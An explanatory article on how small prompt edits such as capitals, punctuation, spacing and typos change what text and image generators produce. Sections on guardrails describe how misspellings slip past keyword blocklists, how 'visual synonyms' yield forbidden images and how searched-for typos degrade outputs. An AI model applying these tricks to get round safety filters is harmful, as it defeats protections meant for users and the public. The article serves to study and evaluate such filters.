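# How small changes in a prompt alter what AI image and text generators produce, and why safety filters miss them

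## What happens to a prompt between typing and output?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text or pictures after training on very large collections of existing ones. The text a user gives it is the prompt. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both answer prompts with text, and ChatGPT also makes pictures. By November 2026, people were creating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

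Developers add guardrails, which are any measures meant to stop a model from producing disallowed output. The model and its guardrails both work from the exact text of the prompt, including capitals and commas that a human reader would hardly notice. A small change to a prompt is an edit to its letter case, punctuation, spacing or spelling, or to a few of its words.

Following one prompt from start to finish shows where such an edit can take effect. OpenAI's documentation for its image generation tool includes a harmless prompt for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf".

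### Tokens

Suppose first that a user asks a text model for a short story about that cat. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the request into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and replaces each with an ID number from a fixed list, its vocabulary. The model receives these numbers instead of letters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word.

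Anthropic's *Tokens*, a lesson for users of Claude, uses the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." as an example. One token per character would make 20 tokens, which is slow and takes a lot of computation to process. One token per whole word would make four, counting the full stop, but the vocabulary would then need an entry for every rare word. Most tokenizers use something in between, and the lesson splits the sentence into five tokens: "The", " token", "izer", " rocks" and the full stop, with each space attached to the word after it.

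A tokenizer splits text mostly according to how often each string occurred in the text it was built from, so common words get a single token and rare ones are split into several. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, give the example of the typo "teh", which is more likely to be a single token in a tokenizer built from web pages than in one built from carefully edited text. They compared 14 tokenizers in common use or of unusual design, with vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000. Some split "we'll" in two by rule, while others can keep it whole. Two models can therefore receive the same string as quite different token sequences.

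An ID number means nothing in itself. The model uses it to look up an embedding, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers that training has adjusted so that "cat" and "kitten" end up close together. Anthropic describes a model as "locked to a tokenizer" because it has learned what token 4062 means and has no separate access to the word behind the number. If an edit turns a word into a different token, or into three, the model starts from different numbers, and it can only have learned from training that the two versions are related. Even "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can get different tokens, a duplication that *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) treats as a known problem.

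The way text is split into tokens can also change between versions of a product. Anthropic announced that the new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same text into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*).

### Sampling and seeds

The model uses the embeddings to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. After "The otter wore an orange", the model might assign most of the probability to "scarf" and a little to "hat".

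Picking the next token is called sampling, and it usually involves chance. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* explains the two main settings. Temperature controls how random the choice is; at 0 the system always takes the most probable token. Top-p removes unlikely candidates. If tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-p is 0.5, the system excludes C and chooses between A and B.

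A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one run. The same prompt with the same seed should give the same output, but Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" at this. Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee it either. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports asking a Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

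The answers differed because of rounding. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The chip rounds as it adds, so a different order can give a very slightly different total. Usually this has no visible effect. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives a birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so once answers diverge, they tend to keep diverging. When the engineers made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

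A small change to the prompt can act through the same mechanism. It shifts the probabilities slightly, the model picks a different token, and the rest of the answer diverges from there. But the experiment also shows that answers can differ even when the prompt stays the same, so a different answer after an edit does not prove that the edit caused it.

### From prompt to picture

Now suppose the user wants a picture of the cat. Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise. *oboro* (Mizutani, Matano and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on a Japanese image generator, lists three typical parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, a denoiser guided by those embeddings produces a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands that version into pixels.

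The denoising happens in steps. Imagen, a Google system introduced in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), starts from pure random noise. At each step, the model estimates what the clean picture would look like and moves partway towards it. This produces a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which two other models enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024. A seed fixes the random choices, including the starting noise, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture.

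The prompt acts at every one of these steps. Imagen estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt's embeddings and once without, and combines the two estimates using a number w, the guidance weight:

guided estimate = w × (estimate with prompt) + (1 − w) × (estimate without prompt)

This is the same as taking the estimate without the prompt and adding w times the difference the prompt makes. The formula leaves that difference unchanged when w is 1 and exaggerates it when w is higher. Saharia and colleagues found that raising this weight makes the picture match the text more closely, but past a point the colours become garish and unnatural. If a small edit to the prompt shifts the estimate made with it, guidance multiplies that shift by w. Only experiments can show how much this changes the finished picture.

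Image generators use different text encoders. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, uses only CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to match captions with pictures. CLIP handles objects and styles well but is weaker on syntax. Stable Diffusion 3 therefore adds T5, a language model trained only on text, to two versions of CLIP, and Lumina-Image 2.0 uses Google's language model Gemma. According to Mizutani and colleagues, CLIP determines what to draw and T5 determines how to draw it, including spatial relations such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. In the sample prompt, who wears the scarf depends on syntax, and a generator that uses only CLIP has less information to work that out.

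Some image generators do not use diffusion. OpenAI (2025) described the image generation in its GPT-4o model as autoregressive, unlike that in its earlier DALL·E. An autoregressive model generates a picture piece by piece, basing each piece on those before it, much as a text model generates a sentence. The explanation of starting noise does not apply to such a system.

### Where the guardrails sit

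A system card is a document in which developers describe a new system's risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) is old, but its list of safeguards is still useful. ChatGPT, which passed users' requests to the image generator, was trained to refuse some of them. A keyword filter, or "blocklist", stopped prompts containing listed words. A classifier, a model trained to score text or images for harm, checked users' messages. ChatGPT then rewrote the remaining requests as fuller prompts, and a second classifier checked each image before the user saw it.

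The rewriting serves quality as well as safety. In 2023 it removed the names of public figures, made branded objects generic, and added detail that users had left out. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting might change a prompt's meaning, and early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human features to things that were not human. The current tool still rewrites prompts. For the cat and the otter, OpenAI shows a revised prompt in which the otter wears the scarf, both animals are "cute and friendly", and the style is heartwarming. The user's prompt didn't make clear which animal wore the scarf and mentioned no mood. The generator may therefore receive different text from what the user typed, and a rewrite could just as easily correct a typo as build on it.

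OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a more recent arrangement. Classifiers first examine the request and can refuse it before image generation begins. A "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to apply its content policies to both text and images, then checks everything that goes into the generator. The same model checks the finished picture and can withhold it. In thinking mode, where the system reasons before it draws, the model is also trained to turn a bad request into a safe one. The card does not describe a keyword filter.

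OpenAI tested these layers with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader used the consensus of ten judgements to decide which images broke the rules. OpenAI then counted how many of the rule-breaking images each layer would have caught. It reports totals for each layer, and the overlaps can be calculated from them by subtraction.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
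|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the rules | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Caught by both layers | 469 (68.5%) | 173 (37.3%) |
| Caught by the image check only | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check only | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In standard mode, the two checks disagreed about 189 of the 685 images, more than a quarter, and the prompt check alone would have let through 156. In thinking mode, the checks disagreed about half of the images. Thinking mode missed a larger share of a much smaller pool, so the final results were nearly equal, with 99.1% of outcomes safe in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. The prompts were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the figures do not represent ordinary use. The test did not isolate the effect of small prompt changes, but it does show that prompt checks and image checks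 catch different things.

The successor, Images 2.5, kept the same general design, with a language model running checks at the first stage. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, its two versions showed users an unsafe image 1.09% and 1.41% of the time on adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of those differences is statistically significant. The April test had put the rate for Images 2.0 at about 0.9%, so these rates depend heavily on how the test is done.

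### Small changes, and changes that add meaning

The sample prompt can illustrate all five kinds of small change.

| Kind | Edit | Would a person read the same request? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter case | "Gray" for "gray" | Yes |
| Spacing | Two spaces before "hugging" | Yes |
| Spelling | "grey" for "gray", or a typo | Yes |
| Punctuation | A full stop at the end | Yes |
| Punctuation | A comma after "otter" | Perhaps not: the scarf may now be the cat's |
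| Wording | "cuddling" for "hugging" | Very nearly |
| Wording | "a friendly gray tabby cat" | No: the mood is new |

A change is meaning-preserving if a person would still read the same request afterwards, and the way to test this is to ask readers. For their benchmark, Altıntaş and colleagues had native speakers of five languages prepare the altered versions of simple questions. Nobody would notice some of the edits on a screen, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin letter. Others come from everyday habits, like typing Turkish on an English keyboard, so that "ş" becomes "s".

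The same kind of edit can change the meaning of one prompt and not another. Capitalizing a letter usually leaves the meaning intact, but it turns a turkey into Turkey. Whether a change in output is a fault depends on whether the edit changed the meaning. A generator that makes the cat smile after the user adds "friendly" is working correctly. If adding a second space reliably produces the same smile over many seeds, the generator is responding to something that no reader would count as part of the request. Similarly, a filter may be quite right to classify a prompt differently when an edit changes what the user is requesting.

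OpenAI found in 2023 that early versions of DALL·E 3 were prone to "visual synonyms", innocent words that produce a picture the rules forbid. Substituting one for a forbidden word is hard to classify, because the wording makes a new, harmless request but the picture still fulfills the old one. OpenAI judged such prompts by the picture and concluded that prompt checks were a weak point that needed other layers of protection behind them.

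### One prompt, several readers

The filter and the generator process the prompt differently. A keyword filter compares strings of characters. A prompt classifier has its own tokenizer and training, which may differ from the generator's. The generator may have two or three text encoders, and its input may be a rewritten prompt that the first filter never checked.

An edit can therefore affect the filter without affecting the generator, or the reverse. A zoo's image tool might block only the word "otter". If a user types "ottter" by accident, the rule doesn't match the misspelled word, but the generator may well draw an otter anyway. Misspelled prompts are common enough that Saharia and colleagues made them a category in their test set for image generators. The rule can also produce false positives. If it matches parts of words, it blocks a request for a sign reading "No otters today", even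 though the user wants no animal in the picture.

Testing a guardrail therefore requires checking both how the filter classifies an altered prompt and what the generator produces from the same text.

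## Why can a capital letter or a comma change the output?

An edit can affect a model's output only if it changes the token IDs the model receives. Capitalizing a letter usually does, because most text models' tokenizers preserve capitals. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn et al., 2026) lists how several tokenizers split the same words in different letter case. In this selection from its results, dots mark token boundaries.

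| As typed | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| running | running | running | running |
| Running | Running | Running | Running |
| RUNNING | RUN · NING | RUNNING | R · UN · NING |
| RuNnInG | Ru · N · n · In · G | Ru · N · n · In · G | Ru · N · n · In · G |
| unbelievably | un · belie · vably | un · bel · iev · ably | un · bel · iev · ably |
| UNBELIEVABLY | UN · BEL · IE · V · AB · LY | UN · BEL · IEV · AB · LY | UN · B · EL · I · EV · AB · LY |
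| UnBeLiEvAbLy | Un · Be · Li · Ev · Ab · Ly | Un · Be · Li · Ev · Ab · Ly | Un · Be · Li · Ev · Ab · L · y |

Vocabularies favour common strings, so all three have an entry for "running" but none for "RuNnInG", which the tokenizer builds from smaller pieces. These pieces can give little clue to the word's meaning. Nothing about "Li" or "Ev" suggests "unbelievably", and "Li" probably appears far more often as a surname in a model's training data.

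Typos break words up in the same way. Altıntaş and colleagues, who give the example of "doctro" for "doctor", found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to handle typos less well, because one wrong letter replaces a familiar token with an unfamiliar set of pieces.

An edit can also change the token IDs without changing the number of tokens. "Running" and "running" are each a single token in all three models, but they have different IDs and embeddings. Over a whole prompt, the change in length is modest. The test prompts averaged 202 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Full capitals made them 7.7% longer, and all lower case made them 0.06% shorter.

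### From tokens to an answer

The model then revises the embeddings in a series of layers. As *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains, each layer produces a new list of numbers, or vector, for every token. In the usual kind of text generator, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. A capital letter in the first word of a prompt can therefore alter the vectors of every word that follows, while a full stop at the end affects only what comes after it.

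Layers move information between tokens by an operation known as attention. For each token, the model gives every token up to that point a relevance score, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all those tokens)

The model then mixes information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, which score relevance differently.

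The weights always add up to 1, so raising one token's weight lowers the others. Suppose four tokens have equal scores and therefore a weight of 0.25 each. If an edit raises one token's score by 1, its weight rises to about 0.48 and the other three fall to about 0.17 each.

After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to score every entry in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. An edit is more likely to change the output visibly when the top tokens have similar probabilities. A small shift makes no visible difference if "scarf" has a probability of 95% and "hat" has 2%, but it can reverse their order if they have 41% and 40%. In the Feynman test, rounding differences were enough to reverse the order, and swapping one embedding for another changes the numbers far more than rounding does.

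### What capitals do to attention

Dillitzer and colleagues tested whether letter case alone changes how a model distributes its attention. They used 13 models: seven text models that answer directly, two text models that write out their reasoning first, and four vision-language models, which also accept images. All were small by current standards, with at most 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

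Each test question had a known correct answer, which appeared in the prompt. The researchers put that answer in one letter case and the surrounding text in another, using 15 combinations and keeping the words, punctuation and spacing the same. Before the model generated anything, they measured what share of the attention in its final layer went to the correct answer.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 4.2% with ordinary text. Putting the answer in capitals raised it to 6.3%, and alternating case raised it to 7.0%. Capitalizing only the first letters added about 0.4 percentage points. Capitals raised the share in all seven text models that answer directly, although in the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, it rose only from 1.2% to 1.3% on one benchmark.

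Some of this may come from how the researchers measured attention. They added up the weights of all the tokens in the answer, so an answer that splits into more tokens can get a higher total. To check, they used sentences in which the edit did not change the number of tokens. The paper says the token IDs were unchanged too, but that can't be right, because the model would then have received identical input. Capitals still raised the target word's share of attention by 0.54 points, and alternating case raised it by 2.35, so splitting does not explain the whole effect. Capitals had a much larger effect on the benchmarks, 2.1 points, but the sentences there were different, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from splitting.

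A shift in a model's internal attention need not change what it writes, so a further experiment looked at the output directly. The researchers took 500 neutral sentences, such as one about a cautious driver measuring a warm blanket, and chose a target word in each. They varied only the letter case and asked Qwen2.5-7B which single word had received its "primary focus". The model named the target word 12.6% of the time with ordinary text and 93% of the time when only the target was in capitals. Capitalizing just the target's first letter, with the rest of the sentence in its usual case, produced a figure of about 60%. When the whole sentence was in capitals, the figure was 10.8%, which suggests that contrast matters more than capitals as such. The question encourages the model to look for emphasis, so ordinary requests would probably show a weaker effect.

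In tests of Llama 3.1 8B, more attention to the correct answer did not reliably produce more correct answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU-Pro (harder and broader).

| Letter case | Attention to correct answer, ARC | Accuracy, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.4% | 72.7% | 29.6% |
| Everything in capitals | 3.5% | 75.2% | 28.1% |
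| Answer in capitals, rest in lower case | 4.4% | 83.8% | 44.4% |
| Answer in alternating case, rest in lower case | 5.3% | 41.9% | 21.1% |
| Answer in lower case, rest in capitals | 3.3% | 71.8% | 29.0% |

Putting the correct option in capitals raised scores by 11 points on ARC and 15 on MMLU-Pro, but it also pointed the model to the answer, a hint that a user who needed the answer couldn't give. Putting everything in capitals gives no such hint, and it changed scores only slightly. The 2.6-point gain on ARC amounts to three questions, since the scores imply a sample of about 117.

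Standing out was not enough to make the model choose an option, though. Alternating case marks the correct option at least as plainly as capitals do and attracted more attention to it, yet accuracy on ARC fell by 31 points. A lower-case answer among capitals also stands out, but it made almost no difference. Dillitzer and colleagues conclude that models have learned to treat capitals as a sign of importance, which is how people use them, whereas alternating case garbles the word.

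Their measurements of the model's internal vectors fit this. They compared the layer 24 vectors for the altered text with those for ordinary text using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.50 for capitals and 0.34 for alternating case, so even capitals moved the vectors a long way.

On SQuADv2, where the model has to find the answer in a passage, even putting the answer in capitals increased attention to it without improving accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the answer's share of attention rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, but the exact-match score stayed at 29.7%. In Mistral 7B, the share rose from 1.2% to 3.2% while the score fell slightly.

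### Does reasoning protect a model?

The two text models that reason before answering, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, showed much smaller effects. Attention rose by at most 0.23 and 0.07 percentage points, respectively, and accuracy mostly changed by less than half a point. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning reduces the effect of letter case because the model restates the problem in more abstract terms, which leave the case out.

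That is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The researchers measured attention before either model had written any reasoning, so the reasoning can't have kept the shifts small. The correct answer also received very little attention to begin with. On ARC, alternating case raised its share in Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 0.6% to 1.0%, which is proportionally about as large as the rise in Qwen2.5-7B from 6.1% to 10.4%.

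The accuracy figures are no more helpful. With unaltered prompts, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 6.8% on ARC and gpt-oss-20B scored 0.9%, both far below what guessing would achieve. Something other than difficulty must have lowered the scores, perhaps the way the test collected answers, and scores that close to zero have almost no room to fall when the prompts are altered. A convincing test would need reasoning models that can do the task with unaltered prompts.

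The pattern was reversed in the vision-language models. The researchers changed the letter case of a written description but not the picture. Writing the whole description in capitals reduced attention to the picture by 9% to 29%, depending on the model. Averaged over all the letter-case styles, attention to the picture fell slightly more in the two reasoning models than in the two that answer directly.

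### The same text with different tokens

A capital letter changes both the text and how the tokenizer splits it into tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) separated the two by changing only the split. A tokenizer always splits a given string the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. For example, a model normally receives "probable" as one token, but it could also receive it as "prob" and "able". Both versions represent the same text with different token IDs.

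Models work partly from the text and partly from the token IDs, so an unusual cut can affect the output without turning the prompt into gibberish. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, 50 passages of encyclopedia text in an unusual cut, each followed by the same passage in its normal cut. They measured how well the model predicted the normal version. Without the first copy, its average surprise was about 2.5 nats per token, which corresponds to giving each correct token a probability of roughly 8%. With the copy, it was 0.06 nats, or about 94%. The model could evidently use the first copy to predict the second, despite the different cut. Versions from early in its training were much worse at this.

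Differences still remained inside the model. The researchers split the prompt into tokens in normal and unusual ways and compared the last token's vector at each layer. In the early and middle layers, the gap between the vectors shrank during training but did not close. It grew in the final layer, which determines the next token.

Those differences affected the output. The main test was HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks with automatic checks. The model always chose the most probable next token, so any variation came from the cut, apart from rounding effects. For five of the tasks, the researchers tried 256 different cuts of the same prompt, and between 1 and 13 cuts per task led to a working program. Qwen3-8B was hardly affected, while models in the Gemma and Pythia families were affected much more. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across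 Languages* (2026) used the same approach, including cutting text into single characters, and found that robustness also depends on the language.

Jain and colleagues compared typos with unusual ways of splitting the prompt into tokens, which bears on how much of a typo's effect comes from the tokenizer. They used the coding benchmark HumanEval and made typos by doubling letters or replacing them with neighbours on the keyboard. The model attempted each task many times, with new typos or a new split for each attempt, and the researchers counted the tasks it solved at least once. It solved more tasks with typos than with unusual splits, however many attempts it had. It solved the most with the unaltered prompt and ordinary random sampling.

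Jain and colleagues reason that if typos acted only by changing the tokens, the two sets of results should be nearly the same. They aren't, so the tokenizer accounts for only some of the effect, and a substantial part must come from the changed text itself.

The comparison can't show what percentage "some" is, because the two treatments were not equally strong. Unusual cuts split the prompts into more pieces than typos did. The researchers also confined the typos to the plain-English description of each task, and they report no such limit for the cuts. The recut prompts were quite possibly just further from anything the model had seen in training. The experiment does establish that the cut matters by itself, since a model can fail a task it would otherwise solve even when no visible character has changed.

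### Commas and full stops

Punctuation marks are generally separate tokens, so adding a comma inserts a new vector into the sequence. Models appear to use these vectors for more than marking a pause. A token's vector can draw only on what comes before it, so the full stop is the first place where information about the whole sentence is available. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* therefore treats it as a natural place to look for that information.

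*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) describes a test on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which researchers set the vectors of nearly all the tokens to zero and kept only those of full stops and question marks. From layer 7 onwards, the model could still answer questions well. When they erased only the full stops and question marks instead, performance collapsed. By the later layers, the model seems to have moved the information it uses from the words into the punctuation.

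Other models rely on punctuation less, so a full stop does not necessarily play the same part in every system. In a DeepSeek model, the punctuation vectors were enough by themselves only in the first and last layers. In a Gemma model, they were enough at layers 12, 15 and 17, but they were not both enough and necessary at any layer.

*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that punctuation and small words such as "the" carry a surprising amount of information about the preceding text, and that deleting commas lowers models' scores on tests of knowledge and long-text comprehension. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) catalogues internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a particular kind of input. Several respond mainly to the full stop at the end of a sentence, and another responds to commas, brackets and short function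 words that mark a boundary between clauses.

A comma can change an answer in two ways. It can mark where one clause ends and another begins, as it does for a human reader. It also gives the model an extra place to store information, which is unrelated to what the user meant. This second effect is clearest with a full stop at the end of a request, which adds nothing for a reader but may still add a token that later layers use heavily.

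### Why some image generators ignore capitals

In an image generator, capital letters may never reach the text encoder. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, documents a default setting that turns "Hello World!" into "hello world!" before splitting the text into tokens. The CLIP tokenizer in the MindFormers code library also tidies the spaces and converts everything to lower case before looking for tokens. Rewriting text into a standard form like this is called normalisation.

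T5 tokenizers normally keep capitals. PaddleNLP's documentation for its T5 tokenizer lists an option to convert text to lower case, which is off by default.

The same edit can therefore change the input to one generator but not another. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses only CLIP, so "Gray tabby cat" and "gray tabby cat" produce the same tokens and, with the same seed and settings, should produce the same picture. An extra space between two words also leaves the tokens unchanged. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, a generator from the company Black Forest Labs, combine CLIP with T5, which keeps the capitals, so the two prompts produce different tokens.

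In *CAKES AND PIES*, a post on the FLUX.1 discussion page, the user dudefaceguy reported that a prompt for two dogs eating "cakes and pies" worked as expected, but the same prompt with those three words in capitals gave blurred, chaotic pictures. The user had wanted a protest sign with the phrase on it. The problem persisted in two versions of FLUX.1, at different resolutions and with different sampling methods. This evidence is anecdotal. The post doesn't give the number of pictures or compare the two spellings over a set of seeds, and many other prompts in capitals may work well. The report is consistent with how the tokenizers work, since an encoder that received only lower-case text could not have produced the difference.

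Some CLIP models don't convert capitals to lowercase. OpenCLIP also supports models that use a text encoder taken from a language model, and for those the default setting only cleans up whitespace.

### What a full stop does to CLIP

The default cleaning keeps punctuation, so a comma or full stop in the prompt normally reaches the encoder as a token. OpenCLIP has an optional stricter setting that deletes punctuation, turning "Hello, World!" into "hello world".

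The encoder then has a fixed number of places to fill, usually 77 in CLIP models, and software fills the unused ones with padding, a meaningless token. *Padding Tone* (2025) describes a test of whether six generators ignore this padding, using 500 prompts and ten seeds for each. The researchers replaced the vectors of either the padding or the prompt's own tokens with vectors from an empty prompt, and compared the resulting pictures.

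In Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, replacing the padding made almost no difference. In LLaMA-UNet, whose developers had trained the text encoder further for image generation, the padding alone produced pictures that matched the prompt better than the prompt's own tokens did. The text encoders in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 put little information into the padding, but the text vectors and the picture keep updating each other during denoising, which adds information to the padding. Without padding, FLUX.1 often missed key details.

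The test did not include commas or full stops, but each one takes the place of padding. In some generators the padding helps determine the picture, so a punctuation mark can change the picture even if the mark has no meaning.

In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) tested changes in punctuation, though for search rather than image generation. CLIP can rank existing pictures by how well they match a written query. The researchers used seven CLIP models to rank about a million video frames for each of 190 queries from a yearly video-search competition. They then altered the queries and ranked the frames again. The edits included typos, changes in letter case and punctuation, shortening to keywords, synonyms and paraphrases.

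Most of the models gave identical rankings for upper and lower case, as expected from their tokenizers. Tran and Rossetto point out that a single full stop at the end of a query should not alter the results, but small edits of this kind did change the rankings. They use the full stop as an example and do not report a separate figure for it in their discussion.

To measure the changes, they used two quantities. The first is instability, which is how much the ranking changed:

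instability = 1 − rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap compares two ranked lists from the top down. It calculates the share of items the lists have in common at each depth, then averages those shares, giving more weight to the top. In this study the weight falls by 1% with each step down. Instability ranges from 0 for identical lists, which have an overlap of 1, to 1 for lists with nothing in common. (The formula in the paper contains an extra division that would give even identical lists an overlap of only about 0.05. It must be a misprint, because the reported results would be impossible with it.) Tran and Rossetto fitted a statistical model to all their results and estimated a baseline instability of 0.57, so substantial reshuffling was normal. Rewording a query or cutting it down to keywords caused more reshuffling than typos or punctuation changes.

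The second quantity is brittleness, which relates the change in the ranking to the size of the change in the encoder's numbers:

brittleness = log(instability × average distance between different queries ÷ distance between the original and the altered query)

"Distance" here means how far apart two queries are after encoding. It is divided by the average distance between unrelated queries so that models with different scales can be compared. Suppose that average is 0.5. A full stop moves a query by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2, while a paraphrase moves it by 0.1 and causes an instability of 0.6. The paraphrase changes the ranking three times as much, but the ratio inside the logarithm is 10 for the full stop and only 3 for the paraphrase. The model is therefore more brittle towards the full stop, because the ranking changes more relative to how far the query moved.

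Tran and Rossetto found that rewording caused the most instability, while trivial edits, such as changes to punctuation and case, caused the most brittleness. Case could matter only in models that don't convert text to lower case. Two of the seven models use text encoders that come from language models. Two models did better because of their training or text encoder, but neither was immune. The researchers think the boundaries between results in CLIP's numerical representation are so thin that a very small change can move a prompt across them.

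The measure itself may explain part of this. Instability can't exceed 1, so large movements always look mild in proportion. Among a million video frames, many must be nearly tied for the same query, so a slight shift will reorder frames that a person could hardly tell apart. The formula counts that as instability just as it would count a swap between a cat and an otter. Generating a picture also differs from sorting a list. The generator builds the image over many steps, and a shift that reorders search results may leave the finished picture looking much the same.

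## How much do small changes alter generated images?

How much a small change alters a picture depends heavily on how researchers choose the change. Two or three altered characters are usually enough to spoil the match between prompt and picture when researchers search for the most damaging typo, but most pictures match the prompt about as well as before when the typos are random.

The main tests all use CLIPScore. It compares the vectors that CLIP produces for a text and for a picture:

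CLIPScore = 100 × cosine similarity of the two vectors (or 0 if that is negative)

Pictures that fit their prompts usually score around 25 to 35 out of 100. After editing a prompt, researchers compare the new pictures with the original prompt, so a lower score means that the pictures fit the user's request less well. The score can fail to reflect changes that still fit the original prompt. If that prompt asks for a dog and the edit turns a poodle into a terrier, the score may not change.

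### Searching for the worst typo

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, tested Stable Diffusion with mistakes that people might make. In the prompt "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky," they changed "red" to "rde" (a typo), replaced the "o" in "on" with a zero (a look-alike character), and changed "red" to "read" (a sound-alike spelling). The typos also included changes of letter case, but Stable Diffusion's CLIP tokenizer normally converts text to lowercase, so the effects presumably came from the other edits.

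To find out which words mattered most, the researchers first deleted each word in turn and generated pictures without it. They then made five random edits to the most important word and kept the one that changed the pictures most. If the change was still below a set threshold, they moved on to the next word.

These are the results for typos, with 100 prompts from each source. The prompts averaged 9 to 12 words.

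| Source of prompts | Characters changed | CLIPScore before | CLIPScore after | People judged the match clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | 2.9 | 27.6 | 23.2 | 84% |
| DiffusionDB (prompts for image generators) | 2.3 | 29.2 | 22.7 | 77% |
| LAION-COCO (machine-written captions) | 2.1 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 80% |
| SBU (photo captions) | 3.0 | 25.0 | 19.7 | 84% |

For the last column, three people rated how well the pictures fitted the original prompt. An edit counted as a success if the rating fell by more than one point. The researchers left out prompts whose rating rose by more than one point, which raises the percentages slightly. Look-alike characters had a similar effect with slightly fewer edits. Sound-alike spellings required changing five or six characters.

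Much of the damage came from the search, which took about 15 to 21 rounds of generating and comparing pictures for each prompt. When fewer than half the words contained an edit, the better search methods lowered the score more than twice as fast as random typos did. When Gao and colleagues instead picked the important words by intuition and altered them at random, many of the prompts still produced correct pictures. Their percentages therefore show how much harm a well-chosen typo can do, but are a poor guide to the effect of a typical one.

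The researchers altered characters rather than whole words because the existing word-substitution tools they tried changed the meaning of the prompts. The tools turned "red ball" into "red orchis" and "wooden chair" into "wooden chairwoman". A generator should produce a different image for those prompts.

An edit that changes the prompt's encoding only slightly can still make the picture much worse once denoising starts, so the text encoder is not the only weak point. Gao and colleagues compared how far an edit moved the prompt's encoding with how far it lowered the pictures' scores. When they chose typos only to move the encoding, the picture score fell by about 0.21 points for each point of similarity the prompt lost. When they looked for typos that spoiled the picture but kept the encoding close to the original, the score fell by 0.46 points for each point of similarity lost.

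Spaces can matter too. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which tests Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, also uses edits chosen to do as much harm as possible. Several of its examples replace a space with a letter, turning "stop sign" into "stopssign". CLIP's text cleaning removes extra spaces, but it can't undo this kind of edit.

### How often a random typo does damage

In *ProTIP*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) estimated what share of random typos make generated images worse. They took captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and altered about 10% of the words in each by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing a letter, as in "whote" for "white".

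Changing a single letter can also change a prompt's meaning, for example from "a red ball" to "a red bell". To exclude such cases, the researchers kept only edits that left the prompt's CLIP encoding close to the original. This check is imperfect because the generators they tested also rely on CLIP-type encoders. If a person would understand a typo but CLIP encodes it very differently from the original word, the check could discard it, which would make the generator look more robust than it is.

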